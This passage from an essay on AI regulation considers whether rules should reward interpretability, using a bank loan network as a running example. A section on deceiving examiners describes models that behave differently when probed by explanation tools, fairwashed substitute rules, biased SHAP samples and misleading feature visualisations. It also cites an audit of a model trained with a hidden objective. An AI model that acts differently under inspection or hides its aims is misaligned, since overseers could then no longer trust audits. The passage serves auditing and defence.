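The loan network would easily pass ControlAI's kind of test. It can only return a number between 0 and 1, so the bank can justify the network's limits without knowing which applicants it misjudges. A bank regulator would need to require proof of a property that protects borrowers, such as a guarantee that more debt never lowers the predicted risk. It would also have to specify the range of applicants that the proof must cover. Otherwise, a bank whose network violates the property at high incomes could limit the proof to people earning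 less than $200,000.

### The Red Cross test for weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022) urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Autonomous weapons select and strike targets without further human intervention once someone activates them.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) makes the legal argument. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. If a weapon is so opaque that its user cannot anticipate what it will strike, the user cannot direct it at such a target. The ICRC is especially worried about weapons that keep learning after launch, and about swarms, whose behaviour a commander could at best predict in probabilities.

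Understanding the mechanism is not enough to pass this test. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. An engineer can explain a pressure plate completely, but whoever lays the mine doesn't know who will step on it. The ICRC therefore also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the others by type of target, duration, area and situation. Such restrictions can make a weapon's effects easier to predict without making its software easier to understand. For example, a gun has fewer possible effects if it fires only at incoming missiles, at sea and under supervision.

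Whether the ban rewards interpretability work could depend on whether it uses "and" or "or". The 2022 text has "understood, predicted *and* explained", so a weapon would fail if any one of the three were missing. The 2026 paper repeats that wording in one place but has "or" in its summary, which a government could read as banning only weapons that fail on all three counts. Suppose years of trials show that a neural network identifies warships reliably, but nobody can explain how. The "and" wording would ban the weapon until someone could explain it, while a government that read "or" this way could allow it because of its test results.

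Governments would also do much of the checking themselves, since states legally review their own new weapons. They seldom publish these reviews, so a government in a hurry could decide that its understanding was "sufficient", and outsiders would have little evidence to dispute this.

No treaty contains the test yet. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and the opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to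 negotiating one.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Credit for each piece of evidence

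A bank supervisor could give credit for interpretability findings, much as aircraft developers get credit under DO-333 for replacing tests with proofs. In the earlier calculation, the bank's study cost $0.9 million after allowing for legal risk and engineering benefits, and a full exemption saved $2 million. Suppose the supervisor divides that $2 million of compliance work into ten tasks of equal cost and waives one for each sound finding. Five findings would save the bank $1 million, which is more than the study's net cost.

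Under graded credit, a bank might still do better with a simple scorecard than with the network, because a scorecard can earn most of the credits cheaply. If the scorecard earned all ten credits at almost no cost and its poorer predictions cost the bank $1.2 million, the bank would be $0.8 million better off with it. The network would need nine sound findings to beat that. This seems fair, since the scorecard is easier to check and the bank bears the cost of its worse predictions.

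The supervisor also has to tell a real finding from a persuasive chart. One way is to have the bank file its explanation before the supervisor invents 1,000 applicants, including unusual ones. The bank's staff would then use the explanation to predict the applicants' scores without running the network. If every prediction came within two points of the real score, the supervisor could be 95% confident that the explanation would miss by more than that for fewer than about 0.3% of applicants chosen in the same way. The supervisor would know much less about applicants chosen differently, such as those who apply during a recession.

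This test needs a comparison, because a plain regression fitted to the network's scores might predict them nearly as well as the explanation does. If the regression came within two points 90% of the time and the explanation 97%, the supervisor should reward only the difference. The supervisor should also limit the explanation's length, or the bank could submit a copy of the network and call it an explanation. A chart of which factors affected past scores would probably earn little credit. No regulator discussed here uses such a test, and it would suit a loan network much better than a chatbot, because nobody can score a chatbot's answers by their distance from the predicted ones.

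*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes that AI developers present mixed evidence by borrowing the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that outside controls would stop one. Interpretability findings can support a safety case, but controls usually require less understanding of the model. A developer that can choose its argument will probably turn to controls first, like the nuclear applicant who installs a watchdog timer.

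### Safe harbours for limited or verified systems

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would combine severe liability with safe harbours. In "How to not build AGI", part of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the worst risks come from systems that are at once highly capable, autonomous and general. Developers of these systems would be strictly liable for harm. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by making a safety case that its system is small, weak, narrow or passive, or has sufficient guarantees of safety, security and controllability.

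Aguirre also proposes a hard limit on the computation behind any model, starting at 10²⁷ operations, and licences whose conditions become stricter as capability rises. At the strictest level, developers would have to give quantitative guarantees before building a system, each stating the probability of an event and a reason to believe that number. An agency or an auditor it accredits would approve the safety cases, so developers could not declare themselves exempt.

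The bank would qualify almost at once, without having to explain any of its network's scores, because the network is narrow and takes no actions of its own. That makes sense for Aguirre's purpose, since a loan network is not going to escape human control, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the network wrongly refuses.

A company with a general-purpose agent has a harder choice between narrowing the product and trying to produce guarantees that current methods cannot supply for large models. Most companies would choose the first. Aguirre would be content with this, since he wants developers to build controllable tools instead. His plan rewards deep understanding mainly for systems that are capable, autonomous and general, where it is hardest to achieve, so the reward would have little effect until the science improves.

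Other safe harbours require less. Hyperdimensional described a compromise in which companies or a standards body would set best practices for security and risk mitigation, and a company that met them would have an effective safe harbour from liability. Like the RISE Act, this would not make a developer learn anything new unless the standard required an investigation, and the companies that help write the standard have an obvious reason to leave that requirement out.

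### Thresholds based on capability

A capability threshold regulates a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill of this kind, which has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone can easily modify to do so. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules in place.

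The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill lists six, and any one of them makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can do both, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI already in use.

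Neither the sponsors' summary nor Reason's account of the text mentions an exception for well-understood systems. The developer of a model that automates AI research would apparently break the law even if it could explain every neuron, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason. A developer that found signs of a listed trait inside its model and carried on would be easier to convict of recklessness than one that had never looked. Developers would gain less by not looking, however, because the new agency would itself monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities.

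The bill might still create a use for interpretability. According to Sanders and Casar, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Someone would then have to show that the capability was gone and not just hidden, as in Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning. A developer with good evidence from the model's internals would have a better case for keeping the model.

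Reason objects that the bill punishes systems for what they might do instead of the harm they have done. This objection would be strong for a bank's model, because a court can order compensation for a bad loan decision. It is weaker for the disasters that worry the bill's sponsors, who regard AI as a threat to human existence and do not think anyone could repair such harm afterwards. The bill would not affect the bank, even if the bank knew very little about its network.

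### How an explanation can deceive an examiner

A rule that rewards explanations also rewards convincing fake ones, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP are both post-hoc tools that alter a case's details and record how the model's output changes. Many of the altered cases are odd, such as a 22-year-old applicant who has held the same job for 30 years.

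The researchers built models that detected these artificial cases. Such a model discriminates against real people but switches to a harmless rule whenever a case looks artificial, so the tool's explanation reflects the harmless rule. In one experiment, the model used only race to predict who would reoffend, yet the explanations pointed to irrelevant features. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues left the unfair model unchanged and searched for a simple set of rules that imitated it closely but looked fairer. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and the bank's network approves 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The substitute rules match the network's decisions, except that they refuse 50 of the approved men and accept 50 of the refused women. The rules therefore approve 250 of each, which removes the 20-point gap, and they still agree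 with the network on 90% of applicants. An examiner who saw only the rules and the 90% figure would see no sign that the network approves men more often.

Newer attacks can leave the model unchanged. SHAP measures a factor's influence against a background sample of other people, and the company often supplies that sample. Laberge and colleagues showed in *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023) that a company can choose the sample so that a sensitive factor such as sex seems to matter less, while the sample still looks random to an auditor who tests it.

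Auditors have some defences. They can draw the background sample themselves, and Carmichael and Scheirer's *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) offers a way to detect models that treat artificial cases differently from real ones. They can counter fairwashing by measuring approval gaps in the network's own decisions and ignoring the substitute rules.

Looking inside the network does not rule out deception either. Some researchers study a unit by generating images that strongly activate it. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2024), Geirhos and colleagues built image networks in which these pictures showed patterns unrelated to what the units normally did, while the networks behaved almost normally on ordinary photographs. The trick resembled the one that fooled LIME, because the networks handled generated images differently from natural ones. This takes deliberate effort, so it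 matters most where a firm gains a lot by passing. An exemption worth $2 million might tempt some banks, but many more people would be tempted by permission to build a system worth billions.

### What access an auditor needs

An auditor who can only send in test cases and read the scores can catch an unequal approval rate, but will struggle to check an explanation of how the network works. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should be able to examine a model's weights, internal activity, training data, code and documentation.

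In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, and it failed. Four teams and one model are limited evidence, and the training data helped as well as the weights. Even so, a supervisor should hesitate to grant an exemption based on outside tests alone.

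The bank's auditor would also have to check that the audited network is the one the bank uses. The bank could file a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The auditor could then rerun a random sample of real applications on a copy that matches the fingerprint and compare the scores with those the bank gave at the time. Determinism helps because any difference then means that something has changed, whereas a dishonest bank could otherwise blame the difference on random variation.

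Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. *Catastrophic Liability* recommends independent audits that protect trade secrets, and cryptography can help. Yadav and colleagues' *ExpProof* (2025) lets a company prove that it computed an explanation correctly from the model it committed to using, without revealing the weights. That would stop a bank from explaining one network and running another, but it would not fix a misleading method of explanation.

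California has begun to decide who may do this checking. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised framework for AI audits that includes independent verification organisations. Connecticut and Virginia already had such laws. State agencies or the attorney general will enforce the California laws. WilmerHale expects outside verification to become more important to compliance.

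WilmerHale describes a system that recognises auditors but doesn't create a lighter regulatory category for models that pass their audits. The system could still help interpretability work, because a regulator that wants to give credit for evidence needs someone competent to judge it. How much it helps depends on whether auditors can examine the models' internals. If a bank can choose and pay its own auditor, it may look for a lenient one.

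Another California law, SB 1119, makes audits compulsory but gives them a narrower purpose. It requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The auditors check whether the operator complies with the law, such as its default limits on how long a child can chat. An operator could satisfy most of these requirements without explaining anything about the chatbot's language model.

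### The case for judging outcomes

Many lawyers think the law should set a standard for results and let companies decide how to meet it, rather than reward understanding. Suppose a well-tested opaque model misjudges 1% of 100,000 patients and a model that everyone understands misjudges 3%. A rule that favoured the understood model would lead to 2,000 more mistakes.

Standards based on results also last longer. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* describes liability for harm as future-proof, because lawmakers do not have to update it for each new technique. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with the law professor Gabriel Weil, adds that a company's liability grows with the risks it takes, so nobody has to prescribe safety standards from a distance. A liable bank will study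 its network without a special reward if that is the cheapest way to prevent harm, but it will do more testing instead if that is cheaper.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* suggests how courts could apply this to opaque models. If a model behaves much as a criminal would, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, that behaviour could be enough to send the victim's case to a jury. The victim would not have to find the fault inside the model, so the developer would gain little from not having looked for it.

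Herbosch (2026) takes a position between rewarding explanations and judging only results. He recommends a few targeted procedures, such as robust documentation and clear accountability, and rejects both sweeping ethical mandates and regulatory inaction. These procedures would produce the records that an auditor or court needs, whether or not anyone could explain the model.

The outcome-based view is persuasive where mistakes are common, visible and fixable. Much, but not all, of lending fits that description. A bank finds out within a year or two if its network approved someone who defaults, but nobody finds out if the network refused someone who would have repaid, because she never gets the loan. The bank can check by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom the network would refuse, though it would lose money on some of them. An explanation of why the network refused them could reveal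 part of the problem at less cost.

Outcomes are also a poor guide to rare events. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each time someone uses it, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 tests will show nothing wrong. The laws of war also illustrate the limits of judging by outcomes. The ICRC calls these laws technology neutral, as supporters of outcome-based rules would want, yet concludes that they prohibit weapons too opaque for their users to predict. A commander has to judge whether a strike is lawful before launching the weapon, so that judgment can't depend on the strike's outcome.

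The two approaches can work together if the law sets the same safety standard for every model and lets firms choose their evidence. A bank could meet the standard with tests, or replace some tests with a proof or an explanation that has passed a reliability check. The rule would not favor any technique, and it would reward understanding only where that understanding replaced a test or covered cases that tests cannot reach.
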